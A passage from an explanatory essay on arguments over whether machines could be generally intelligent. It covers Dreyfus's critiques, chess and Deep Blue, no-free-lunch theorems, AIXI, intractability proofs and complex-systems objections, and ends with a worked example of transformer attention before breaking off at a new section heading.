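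This shows that nobody should define "at home" by location. But McCarthy could have made being at home a separate fluent without defining it physically. It would then be hard to say when that fluent holds, as it would be for thousands of other human situations.

McCarthy reviewed the 1992 edition of the book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He complained that Dreyfus had declared symbolic AI to be in decline without studying its recent work, and he pointed to progress in non-monotonic reasoning. That progress answers the charge that logic can't cope with exceptions. But a default rule covers what normally happens, and somebody still has to decide what is normal in a restaurant or a courtroom.

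### The regress of contexts

The sentence "He follows Marx" usually means that someone accepts the ideas of Karl Marx. In another setting, it could mean that he is trailing the comedian Groucho Marx down the street. People rarely notice the ambiguity because they already know what the conversation is about. Dreyfus argued that a program could not get this knowledge from rules. His argument goes as follows:

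1. To understand a sentence or a situation, a program must select the relevant facts and interpret them.
2. Which facts are relevant, and what they mean, depends on the context.
3. The program must therefore recognise the context.
4. It can do so only from the features of the situation. But any number of features might matter, such as the temperature, the day of the week or how many people are present, and each of them could fit several contexts.
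5. To select and interpret these features, the program needs a broader context. At a social gathering, for example, people's clothes usually matter and the number of insects in the room doesn't.
6. The program must recognise the broader context too, so it needs one that is broader still, and so on without end.

Since people do understand each other, the regress must stop somewhere. Dreyfus considered several places.

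The regress of contexts could stop at features that mean the same thing in every context, as a red spot does for a herring gull chick. Dreyfus thought that nobody had found such features for human life, and that a creature with only fixed responses would lack the flexibility he was trying to explain.

It could also stop at a single broadest context, which would be human life as a whole. People don't have to recognise this context because they are always in it, but a programmer would have to describe it. Dreyfus thought this was impossible because people can pick out what is significant in their lives only with some particular interest in mind.

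A more promising possibility is that people update the context they were in a moment ago instead of working it out from nothing. If you were discussing philosophy a minute ago, you probably still are. Dreyfus replied that this replaces a regress to ever broader contexts with a regress to ever earlier ones, and there must have been a first. He suggested that babies start with inborn responses to things like nipples and smiles, and admitted that building such responses into a computer and letting it learn "might be a way out". But he said that nobody in AI was working on this, and that it was unclear how a child could get from fixed responses to flexible ones.

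Dreyfus's own solution was that a person is already in a situation, and facts appear only within it. He denied that people start with neutral facts and then interpret them. This describes how life feels to an adult, but it doesn't explain how anyone first gets into a situation.

The regress is a good argument against a program that needs a rule for every step of interpretation. It is weaker against machines in general, because it assumes that either a child's responses are fixed or the child already understands the context. Responses could also change gradually through experience, and several cues could together suggest a context even if none of them had a fixed meaning. Dreyfus found the transition obscure, but that doesn't make it impossible. Papert accused him of often concluding that no procedure could do something because he couldn't think of one that would, a mistake Papert called the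 "unthinkable fallacy".

Papert's best example was a reply to an earlier version of the argument, in which Dreyfus described a circle. Each word's meaning depends on the context, and the context depends on the meanings of the words, so a machine would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert compared this to two equations:

*x* + *y* = 101  
*x* − *y* = 99

The equations can be solved even though *x* and *y* depend on each other. Adding them gives 2*x* = 200, so *x* is 100 and *y* is 1. In the same way, a program could keep several meanings open for each word until it found a combination that fitted. This avoids the vicious circle but does not entirely avoid the regress. The equations already contain all the unknowns and the relations between them, whereas in a conversation somebody or something first has to work out what the unknowns are.

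### Expertise beyond rules

In a project for the US Air Force, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, studied how people acquire skills. They developed their account in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They described five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. A novice driver learns to change gear at a particular speed. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver makes plans and chooses what to pay attention to. A proficient driver sees at once that he is going too fast for a wet bend but still has to decide what to do, while an expert slows down without deliberating.

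Chess players start with rules such as bringing out the knights before the bishops. According to Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a grandmaster sees what kind of position he is in and which moves are promising because he has experience of thousands of similar positions, not because he applies such rules faster. He also knows when to break a rule, for example by giving up a queen for a pawn, which is usually a terrible idea but occasionally wins the game.

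This changed Dreyfus's view of expert systems, which are programs that do the work of a specialist. Brey reports that Dreyfus had been fairly optimistic about them, since specialists seemed to need little common sense. After the study, he thought they could become competent but never expert. Their builders interviewed specialists and wrote down the rules they gave, but Dreyfus thought the specialists' skill did not come from those rules.

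MYCIN is a problem for this view because, in tests, it did about as well as experts on bacterial diseases. But the tests required the experts to work in the same restricted way as the program, so they may have had little chance to use the skills Dreyfus had in mind.

Dreyfus's evidence that experts don't follow rules came largely from how expertise feels. Papert had already objected to this kind of evidence. He wrote that when he looked at a clear blue sky, he saw no sign of the separate light-sensitive cells in his retina. In the same way, he argued, people could follow rules without being aware of them. Dreyfus replied that people can understand "the idea is in the pen" in a conversation about promising authors and still find it an odd thing to say. He didn't see why it would seem odd if they had an unconscious rule that covered this use of "in".

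Even if Dreyfus was right about human experts, a program might equal them by other means. Chess was an obvious place to find out.

### What Dreyfus said about chess

Dreyfus wrote in the RAND report that a chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. According to *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* (Martin and Williams, 2025), this statement about one game was the source of journalists' reports that Dreyfus had said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. Many people also believed he had said computers would never play good chess, and Dennett told the BBC in 2017 that he had.

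Dreyfus had also written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". In 1967, he lost to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, in a game that Papert had arranged. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with that quotation as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. Papert asked whether Dreyfus would have written the sentence if he had known a strong program was about to appear.

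Thirty years later, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Dreyfus appeared on television with Dennett the next day and said that he had always thought a computer could in principle play chess at world-champion level. Martin and Williams find support for this in the RAND report. Chess has explicit data and rules, and Dreyfus wrote in the report that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit.

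But the report also contains much gloomier statements. Dreyfus classified chess as an "uncomputable" game and wrote that significant progress with such activities would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". He also argued that to judge whether a piece is in danger, a program must consider the rest of the position, including whether other pieces are in danger. He thought that refining the definition of danger would eventually produce a loop, and that the limits of a heuristic chess program would then be "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice".

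Papert replied that programmers define things in terms of themselves all the time. For example, the factorial of a number *n* is *n* times the factorial of *n* − 1, and the factorial of 0 is 1, so the calculation always reaches 0 and stops. Similarly, a program can work out whether a piece is in danger by looking at the dangers that would follow each capture, stopping after a certain number of moves.

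Papert also attacked the distinction Dreyfus drew between chess and checkers (draughts), a game that a program already played well. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore all possibilities to a depth of "as many as twenty moves". With only five options at each move, that is 5²⁰ sequences, or about 95 trillion. A computer that examined a million a second would need three years. Like chess programs, checkers programs examined only a tiny part of the game, so their success gave no reason to think chess was different in kind.

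So his critics invented the claim about ten-year-olds, but he did expect digital computers to make little progress at chess, and he was wrong.

### How Deep Blue escaped the argument

Martin and Williams reconstruct Dreyfus's reasons as an argument by elimination. A computer could play chess well by searching every possibility, by using a mathematical shortcut, or by using heuristics to concentrate on promising moves. If none of these would work, computers could not in practice play chess well.

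A computer cannot play chess by searching through every possible game. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games, so a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 3 × 10¹⁰³ years to check them all.

Nim is a game with a shortcut. Two players take turns to remove matches from several rows. Each can take as many as they like from a single row, and whoever takes the last match wins. Suppose the rows contain 3, 4 and 5 matches. You write the numbers in binary, one above the other, and count the ones in each column:

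| Row | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 matches | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 matches | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 matches | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 2 | 1 | 2 |

You win by always leaving an even number of ones in every column. Here the twos column is odd, so you take two matches from the first row, which leaves 1, 4 and 5. Your opponent has to change one of the rows, which makes at least one column odd, and you can always make them all even again. A computer called Nimrod played this way at the Festival of Britain in 1951 without looking ahead. Nobody has found a similar rule for chess, although Dreyfus gave no general argument that none could be found.

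The remaining option is to use heuristics. Shannon had suggested that chess programs should examine forceful moves in depth and ignore pointless ones, as human players do. But rules for telling forceful moves from pointless ones hold only when other things are equal. Dreyfus thought that chess masters could see when other things were not equal but would never manage to put this ability into rules.

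Deep Blue had a method that was not on the list. Its memory contained 700,000 games by grandmasters. When it reached a position that had occurred in one of them, it looked up which moves the players had made, how often they had made them, how strong the players were and how the games had ended. It gave a bonus to moves with a good record, and sometimes played one without any further search. (Brey describes the database as a collection of Kasparov's own games, but Martin and Williams draw on articles by two of Deep Blue's engineers.)

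Deep Blue used completely explicit rules to draw on the record of grandmasters' games, so the grandmasters didn't have to explain their moves or even be able to state what they knew. Dreyfus may have been right that experts can't put their skill into words, but that doesn't mean a program can't benefit from it. Martin and Williams regard this as a collaboration between human and machine intelligence, since people had to play the games first.

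The stored games are only part of the explanation. They helped most in the opening, because later positions are much less likely to have occurred before. For the rest of the game, Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula its engineers had tuned with help from strong players. Its heuristics were much cruder than a master's judgement, but with that much search they were good enough. So Dreyfus had also underestimated heuristic search, which he did consider.

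Chess is a poor test of the regress of contexts, though, because its rules determine what can matter. The weather and the opponent's clothes, for example, have no effect on which moves are good. Brey makes a similar point about medicine and economics, where nobody can list every possibility for a program to search.

### Heideggerian AI

Dreyfus also influenced people who were trying to build better machines. He held that people experience things in terms of what they can do with them. In Brey's example, a carpenter at work sees a hammer as something to hit nails with, but might see it as a weapon if an intruder came in. The carpenter sees the use directly, without first seeing a neutral object and then working out what it is for. Dreyfus thought this depended on having a body, with needs and practised ways of moving.

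In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, began building robots that had no central model of their surroundings. Layers of control linked their sensors fairly directly to movement. One layer might make a robot avoid obstacles, and another might make it wander. Such a robot wouldn't spend time proving, as Dennett's R1D1 did, that its movements leave the colour of the walls unchanged, because it doesn't represent that colour. Brey also describes Brooks's later robot Cog, which had artificial senses and movable limbs. Brooks hoped it would learn to coordinate these by interacting with its environment, and perhaps then develop higher forms of intelligence.

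Two other researchers at MIT, Philip Agre and David Chapman, took ideas directly from Heidegger and Dreyfus. Their program Pengi played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Pengi represented things by their role at that moment, such as "the bee that is chasing me", instead of keeping a list of every block and bee.

In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) objected that Brooks's robots responded only to fixed features of their environment, whatever the context, and that Pengi's designers had decided in advance what each role meant and how to respond to it. These systems avoided the relevance problem much as SHRDLU had, because people had limited what could be relevant.

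Dreyfus had more hope for the work of Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist at Berkeley. Freeman recorded electrical activity across the part of a rabbit's brain that processes smell. When a rabbit learned that a smell was significant, a characteristic pattern of activity appeared whenever it sniffed that smell. When the rabbit learned about a new smell, the patterns for the old ones changed too, so they were not fixed records of those smells. Freeman described this in terms of attractors, which are states that a system tends to settle into, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. In his account, each new experience reshapes all the attractors.

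Dreyfus took this as a model of how a brain could respond to significance without storing facts and looking up the relevant ones. It improves on saying that people are simply in a situation, because it describes a mechanism. But Freeman's rabbits had practice with the smells they learned, so his experiments don't explain how a person copes with a combination of circumstances that nobody has met before. Dreyfus concluded that a machine would need a model of a body very much like ours, with our needs, pleasures and cultural background, and he doubted that anyone could build one.

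Wheeler shares much of Dreyfus's interest in Heidegger but thinks Dreyfus's proposal is incomplete until somebody explains how a machine could work that way. *Cognition in Context* divides the relevance problem into how a system acts sensibly within a context and how it adapts to new contexts when there is no limit on what they might be. Wheeler thinks special-purpose mechanisms like those in Brooks's robots can deal with the first part. For example, a cricket that follows only the song of its own species doesn't need to decide that other sounds are irrelevant.

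Wheeler suggests that a system could handle new contexts if its parts continually affected one another, so that the whole could reorganise itself and no part had a fixed job. Dreyfus complained that Wheeler still allowed internal representations some role in skilled action, which Dreyfus considered a misreading of Heidegger. But neither of them explained what would make the reorganisation suit the new context. Such a system can change in a huge number of ways, and most of them would not help someone who smells gas while making tea.

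## Arguments that no machine could be fully general

Dreyfus's argument applied only to machines that work by explicit rules. Other critics have tried to show that no machine could be general, or that nobody could ever build one that was. An argument that applies equally well to human beings can't show that machines must be less general than people. To show that, it needs a premise that exempts people, so its strength depends on that premise.

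### Running any program and finding the right one

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, according to a fixed table of instructions. Turing showed in 1936 that one such machine can simulate any other. Rapaport (2023) explains in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that this universal machine's tape contains the other machine's instructions, which the universal machine fetches and carries out. Ordinary computers can do the same, within the limits of their memory.

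If human behaviour is computable, meaning that some Turing machine could produce it, then a universal computer with enough time and memory could produce it too, which counts against the claim that no machine could be general. But someone or something would still have to find the right program, because a computer whose only program plays noughts and crosses is just as universal and can only play that game.

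There are too many possible programs for a machine to try them all. A string of 100 bits holds only about a dozen letters of text, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ such strings, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that tried a billion of them a second would need 40 trillion years to try them all. It would also need a way to recognise the right program, and an open-ended problem may not come with a test of success.

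Some programs run forever, and no program can identify all of them in advance. Suppose a program, H, could always tell whether a program would stop. You could then write another program, D, that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H's output is "stops" and stops if it is "runs forever". H would be wrong either way, so H can't exist. This is Turing's result, known as the unsolvability of the halting problem.

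Turing proved that no computer can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but people have no known way to do this either. For example, a program that searched for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would never stop, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems are about finding solutions, not just running programs. David Wolpert published one for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published one for search in 1997. Under the learning theorem, all learners do equally well on cases they haven't seen when their performance is averaged over every possible problem, weighted equally.

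Suppose a robot has to learn which of three cupboards, A, B and C, contain mugs. There are 2³ = 8 possible arrangements. The robot has opened A and B and must predict whether C contains mugs. One learning algorithm predicts that C will match B, and another predicts that it won't.

| Mugs in A | Mugs in B | Mugs in C | "C is like B" | "C is the opposite of B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
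| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

Each learner is right in four of the eight arrangements. No other learner could do better, because the arrangements form four pairs whose members differ only in cupboard C. A learner has the same evidence for both members of a pair, so its prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. A learner that guesses at random also averages four out of eight.

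The theorem for search implies that, averaged over all possible landscapes, a program that looks for the highest point by walking downhill does as well as one that walks uphill, provided neither visits the same place twice.

It follows that a learner needs a bias to generalise beyond the cases it has seen. A bias here means a tendency to prefer some of the patterns that fit the evidence over others. Goodman's emeralds are an example, since the evidence alone didn't favour "green" over "grue".

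A learner could still be good at the problems the world actually presents, because they aren't a uniform draw from all possible problems. For example, there are many ways to label every black-and-white picture made of 100 dots as "cat" or "not cat". If one of these labellings is drawn uniformly at random, two pictures that differ by a single dot are no more likely to share a label than any other two. When the labels reflect what real cats look like, two such similar pictures are more likely to share one. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, gives the example of convolutional networks, whose bias seems to suit natural images. These networks use the same small pattern detectors all over the picture, which makes sense because an ear is still an ear wherever it appears.

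The theorems apply to people too. If every arrangement were equally likely, someone guessing about cupboard C would be right half the time on average. We do better in real kitchens because we know something about how people store mugs. So the theorems rule out a learner that is good at everything imaginable, but they give no reason to think a machine couldn't have biases as useful as ours.

### AIXI, a general agent that nobody can build

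In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an agent that is about as general as an agent could be. AIXI, as he called it, receives observations and rewards from its environment and chooses actions to get as much reward as possible. It assumes only that some program generates what it observes. At each step, it does the following:

1. It considers every program that would have produced exactly what it has observed so far, given its own actions.
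2. It gives a program that is *l* bits long a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so shorter programs count for more.
3. It uses all these programs, with their weights, to predict how much reward each possible plan would bring.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and starts again.

Suppose AIXI has seen 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. A 20-bit program that repeats "01" forever gets 1,024 times as much weight as a 30-bit program that repeats it three times and then switches to ones. AIXI therefore predicts that the pattern will continue, but it can revise that prediction if the pattern breaks. It needs no advance information about whether its environment is a chess game or a kitchen.

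AIXI doesn't violate the no-free-lunch theorems, because it is biased toward short programs. Somebody has to choose that bias, since the length of a program depends on the programming language.

But AIXI is uncomputable. To find the programs that fit its observations, it would have to run all of them, including some that run forever without producing anything, and it has no general way to rule these out because the halting problem is undecidable. Hutter also described a computable version that considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for at most *t* steps, but it needs roughly *t* × 2ˡ steps for each decision, so the search is again infeasible when *l* is 100.

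AIXI shows that generality is a coherent idea with an exact mathematical description. AIXI is uncomputable, but people aren't AIXI either, so this doesn't prevent a machine from being as general as a person.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, told a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". As an example, he said that people are bad at chess because they don't have enough memory to explore many sequences of moves.

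Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, as the no-free-lunch theorems suggest. He used "general" to mean that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought that human brains and the large models behind modern AI were both approximately general in this sense. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

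LeCun's example shows that people are not very good at chess compared with computers, but it doesn't show that they lack breadth. Someone can take up chess, cookery and law without being the best possible player, cook or lawyer. Hassabis's definition has the opposite weakness, because "enough time, memory and data" leaves out the practical limits that make the question difficult. A system might be able to learn anything in theory but learn almost nothing in a human lifetime.

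Two months later, LeCun and three other researchers developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They reply to Hassabis that even if brains are approximately universal, people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". They say people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

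Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that generality is the wrong goal for engineers, because a finite supply of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. They attribute this to the no-free-lunch theorem, but it is a different argument, and it assumes that every task needs its own share of the energy. Often one piece of knowledge serves many tasks, as in McCarthy's example that colliding objects make a noise. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure, but they point out that it can hurt performance when the tasks compete. They expect a system that specialises in folding proteins to do it better than one that also has to fold laundry.

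Their alternative, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is the ability to learn to outdo people at anything people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This measure is sensible, and it avoids testing an endless list of tasks one by one. But they don't specify what makes a task useful, and somebody still has to choose which new skills to test.

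This argument is meant to apply to people too, so it can't be a reason to think that machines are less general than people. It is mostly an objection to the word "general". A machine that could learn to beat people at everything they do would prove Descartes wrong, whatever its makers called it.

### Learning to behave like a person

A more technical argument concerns how hard it is to find the right program by learning from data. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is computation. They dispute that machine learning will inevitably reproduce it, and say they have proved that the task is intractable. A problem is intractable if, with every possible method, the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. Large cases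 therefore soon take too long to solve.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect error-free examples of situations and what people do in them, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The resulting program has to fit into a given amount of memory, but it only has to do slightly better than chance. If two out of ten possible responses to a situation are human-like, a program that picks at random will choose one of them 20 percent of the time, so Ingenia's program has to do so slightly more often. Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed every time.

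The proof works by linking this task to another one, which van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. In Perfect-vs-Chance, you receive strings of bits, each with a yes-or-no label. You know that either a small, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which. Earlier work by Shuichi Hirahara implies that this is intractable.
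2. Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method.
3. You could give it the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour.
4. You could then test the program it produced on fresh examples. If the program did noticeably better than chance, you would know that a perfect program existed. If the method kept failing, you would conclude that there wasn't one.
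5. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since no method can do that, Ingenia's method can't exist.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system people build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". However impressive it seems, it will differ from people in a vast number of situations, and rigorous tests will reveal this.

Guerzhoy found the flaw in step 3. The method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the data in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any process that a computer can sample quickly, including scrambling functions that cryptographers designed to be impossible to predict. A method that fails to learn these functions could still be very good at learning what people do. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which theorists had known for decades.

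He illustrates the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same proof would then show that no machine can learn to label the photographs, but neural networks had learned to do this by 2012. It would even show that a machine can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour contains unlearnable parts because people can carry out algorithms, including scrambling functions. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out every algorithm in their heads. For complicated ones they use pen and paper, and if the data include what they write down, learning may become much easier. If the data leave it out, the learner might have to guess messages encrypted with a secret key, which nobody can do but which has little to do with intelligence.

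Ingenia's ideal conditions don't fix the proof either. They make the task easier in some ways, but having to succeed with any source of data makes it much harder. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human-like behaviour is tractable, and he agrees that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues set out to attack the claim that it is inevitable, and they didn't need an impossibility proof to show that this claim lacked support.

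The proof is about producing a mind from examples, so it doesn't rule out human minds, and it would hold even if everything people do were quick to compute. But something did produce human minds, and Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses this against the claim that the task is intractable. He argues that if physical processes can't tractably produce creatures with human language, then either something extraordinarily unlikely happened on Earth or P = NP. If P = NP, then whenever a computer can check a solution quickly, it can also find one quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it, and proofs of intractability like the one about Ingenia depend on assumptions of this kind.

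His dilemma is a little too simple. Intractability concerns how fast the work grows as problems get larger, and evolution had billions of years to produce one kind of mind of one size. It also didn't have to match a target, since its products only had to survive and reproduce. A general proof of intractability can be correct and have no bearing on what actually happens. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that, on three well-known accounts of how evolution made human thinking efficient, the problem evolution had to solve is itself intractable. Human beings evolved anyway, so either all three accounts are wrong or evolution didn't have to solve the hard cases, in which case engineers may not have to either.

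### Relevance and staying alive

The argument about Ingenia depends on treating human thinking as computation. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) deny that human thinking is computation in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. They contrast a "small world", where every problem is well defined, with the "large world" that living things inhabit. An algorithm works with symbols and operations fixed in advance, so it is always in a small world. An organism has to pick out what is relevant, turning the large world into a small one, before it can solve anything. They think even bacteria do this.

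They give several reasons why no algorithm could do it completely:

- Nobody can list beforehand everything that might be relevant in the large world.
- There may be infinitely many such features, since there is no end to the ways of dividing the world up.
- The features that are relevant in different situations have no property in common that an algorithm could look for.
- Deciding where to look for relevant features is another problem of relevance, which leads to a regress much like the one Dreyfus described.

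They also draw a comparison with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system that can express enough arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. They ask why anyone should be able to formalise the world if nobody can completely formalise mathematics. This is only an analogy, and it has the same limits as the one with the halting problem. The physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorems that human thinking goes beyond any Turing machine, but his argument requires people to be reliable judges of the truths that a formal system misses, and nobody has shown that they are.

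Jaeger and colleagues exempt organisms because organisms make themselves. A cell's enzymes drive the reactions that replace its enzymes, and if this cycle stops, the cell dies. Some things are therefore good or bad for the cell itself, which gives it goals of its own. A machine has only the goals that people impose on it, so Jaeger and colleagues argue that nothing can be relevant to it and that algorithms "never even encounter" the problem of relevance.

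This explains well why anything matters to an organism, but less well how the organism knows *what* matters. If gas leaks in your kitchen, a baby asleep in the next room has as much at stake as you do, but only you know what the smell means. You know because you have learned it, not because you are alive. A machine could use the same knowledge to warn you even if it didn't care what happened to you or the baby.

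The listed reasons also apply to people. Jaeger and colleagues write that no "limited being" could construct a universal formal theory of relevance, but people are limited beings and cope without one, so a machine might not need one either. To rebut this, you would have to show that no algorithm could pick out relevant features as well as people do, which is a much stronger claim than that no algorithm could do it perfectly. Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can mimic this process and deny only that they can capture it "in its entirety". They add that even when a machine learns without labelled data, its designer indirectly provides the frame. But evolution also gave people a frame, by giving them particular senses and a particular kind of brain.

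Their conclusion also does not rule out every machine. They say that nothing outside the living world maintains itself as organisms do. If someone built a device that did, their argument would give no reason to deny that it had goals of its own.

### Modelling a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), claim that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. Landgrebe is a mathematician and Smith is a philosopher. In a favourable review, Saba (2022) called theirs perhaps the strongest argument anyone had made against human-level AI. As Rapaport sets it out, the main steps are these:

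1. Engineers could match human intelligence only by writing software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
2. To emulate a system, you need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. The brain is a complex system, and nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
4. Human-level AI is therefore impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex if its behaviour depends on more of its history than the last step or two and if averages can't describe it without losing information. Turbulent water is one of the simplest examples. They compare trying to build human-level AI to trying to build a perpetual motion machine.

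Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith switch between two meanings of "cannot". There may be no known mathematics that predicts complex systems accurately, but that doesn't mean there couldn't be any. To show that such mathematics is impossible, they would need something like the proof that no algorithm solves the halting problem, and they don't have one. They reply that it would take discoveries more far-reaching than calculus, and that great physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg ruled these out, but that is an appeal to authority. One of the books on complex systems that they rely on even describes such systems as algorithmic.

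The premise that machines must emulate the brain is weaker still. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without emulating a human brain. Rapaport distinguishes between emulating a system, which means reproducing how it works in detail, and simulating it, which only requires similar results. He adds that there is no generic brain to emulate. People differ a great deal, and a machine would only have to come within the human range.

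Landgrebe and Smith say that even an approximate model would fail, because its results would "deviate exponentially from reality". This may well be true if the aim is to predict what a particular person will do next week. But one person's behaviour also deviates from another's, and that doesn't show that either of them lacks intelligence.

The second strand of Landgrebe and Smith's argument is about the world rather than the brain. A machine would have to act among complex systems, including people, and they don't think it could do so with inadequate models. But people's models are inadequate too. Drivers can't predict turbulence or each other, and they manage with rough expectations, though they sometimes have accidents. Landgrebe and Smith exempt people because people are complex systems themselves, whereas a computer only runs a mathematical model. They would have to explain why only a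 complex system can cope with other complex systems. The reason can't be that computers are always predictable, since even Turing's small program at Manchester gave answers that he defied anyone to predict.

They also applied the argument to conversation, writing that language is too complex for anyone to even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. They expected inadequate models to make mistakes such as answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question. But you can find out how much data a network needs by training one. In July 2023, seven months after Saba's review, Rapaport observed that ChatGPT arguably produced appropriate responses, although he distinguished this from understanding the conversation.

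## How learned models pick out what matters

A language model can answer a question about one sentence in a long document, even though nobody gave it a rule for which sentence matters. Nearly all language models do this with a mechanism called attention. It is the core of the transformer, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017.

### Queries, keys and values

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. The vector for "hot" starts out much the same in every text. Attention changes it by mixing in information from other tokens. To do this, the model multiplies each token's vector by three tables of learned numbers, called matrices, which gives three new vectors:

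- The **query** stands for the kind of information that would help to interpret the token.
- The **key** stands for the kind of information the token can supply.
- The **value** is the information itself.

To update a token, the model compares its query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on. It multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, which gives a score called the dot product. A high score means a good match. The whole procedure is:

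Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, stacked into tables, and *QK*ᵀ holds the score for every pair of query and key. The model divides the scores by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in a key, to keep them from getting too large. For each query, softmax then raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights that add up to 1. The model multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

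In most language models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so in the sentence "Chilli tastes hot", "hot" can draw on all three words. In this hypothetical example, the query for "hot" is (2, 1, 0, 0), and the first number in each value stands for spiciness and the second for temperature.

| Word | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by √4 | *e* to that power | Weight | Value |
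|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chilli | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (2, 0) |
| tastes | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (1, 0) |
| hot | (0, 0, 1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

The new information for "hot" is 0.67 × (2, 0) + 0.24 × (1, 0) + 0.09 × (1, 1), which comes to (1.67, 0.09). The model adds this to the word's existing vector. If the existing vector was (1, 1), with spiciness and temperature equal, the result is (2.67, 1.09), so "hot" now mostly means spicy.

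Now take "Kettle feels hot", and suppose that "kettle" and "feels" have the same keys as "chilli" and "tastes" but values of (0, 2) and (0, 1). The weights stay the same, and the vector for "hot" becomes (1.09, 2.67), which mostly means high in temperature. (These numbers are invented. A real model's vectors contain thousands of numbers, few of which have such a simple meaning.)

Dreyfus thought a program would need a rule for when "hot" means spicy, more rules for the exceptions, and so on without end. Attention handles both sentences with one formula that contains no rule for "hot". If the text added that the chilli had just come out of the oven, those words could shift the meaning of "hot" back toward temperature.

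The regress of contexts also depended on the assumption that a program must recognise the context before it can interpret anything in it, but a transformer has no such step. It has many layers, each with several sets of query, key and value matrices working in parallel. Each layer adjusts the vectors a little and passes them to the next. The model therefore works out the words and their context together, as one solves for *x* and *y* together in Papert's equations.

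Attention is a crude answer to the problem Dennett's robots faced, because it gives every token in the text a weight, much as R2D1 labelled every implication. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million comparisons for each set of matrices, and one ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many. R2D1 got stuck because it considered its implications one by one, but computer chips can make huge numbers of these comparisons at once. A transformer also weighs only the tokens in the text, not everything that follows from them.

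### What training adds

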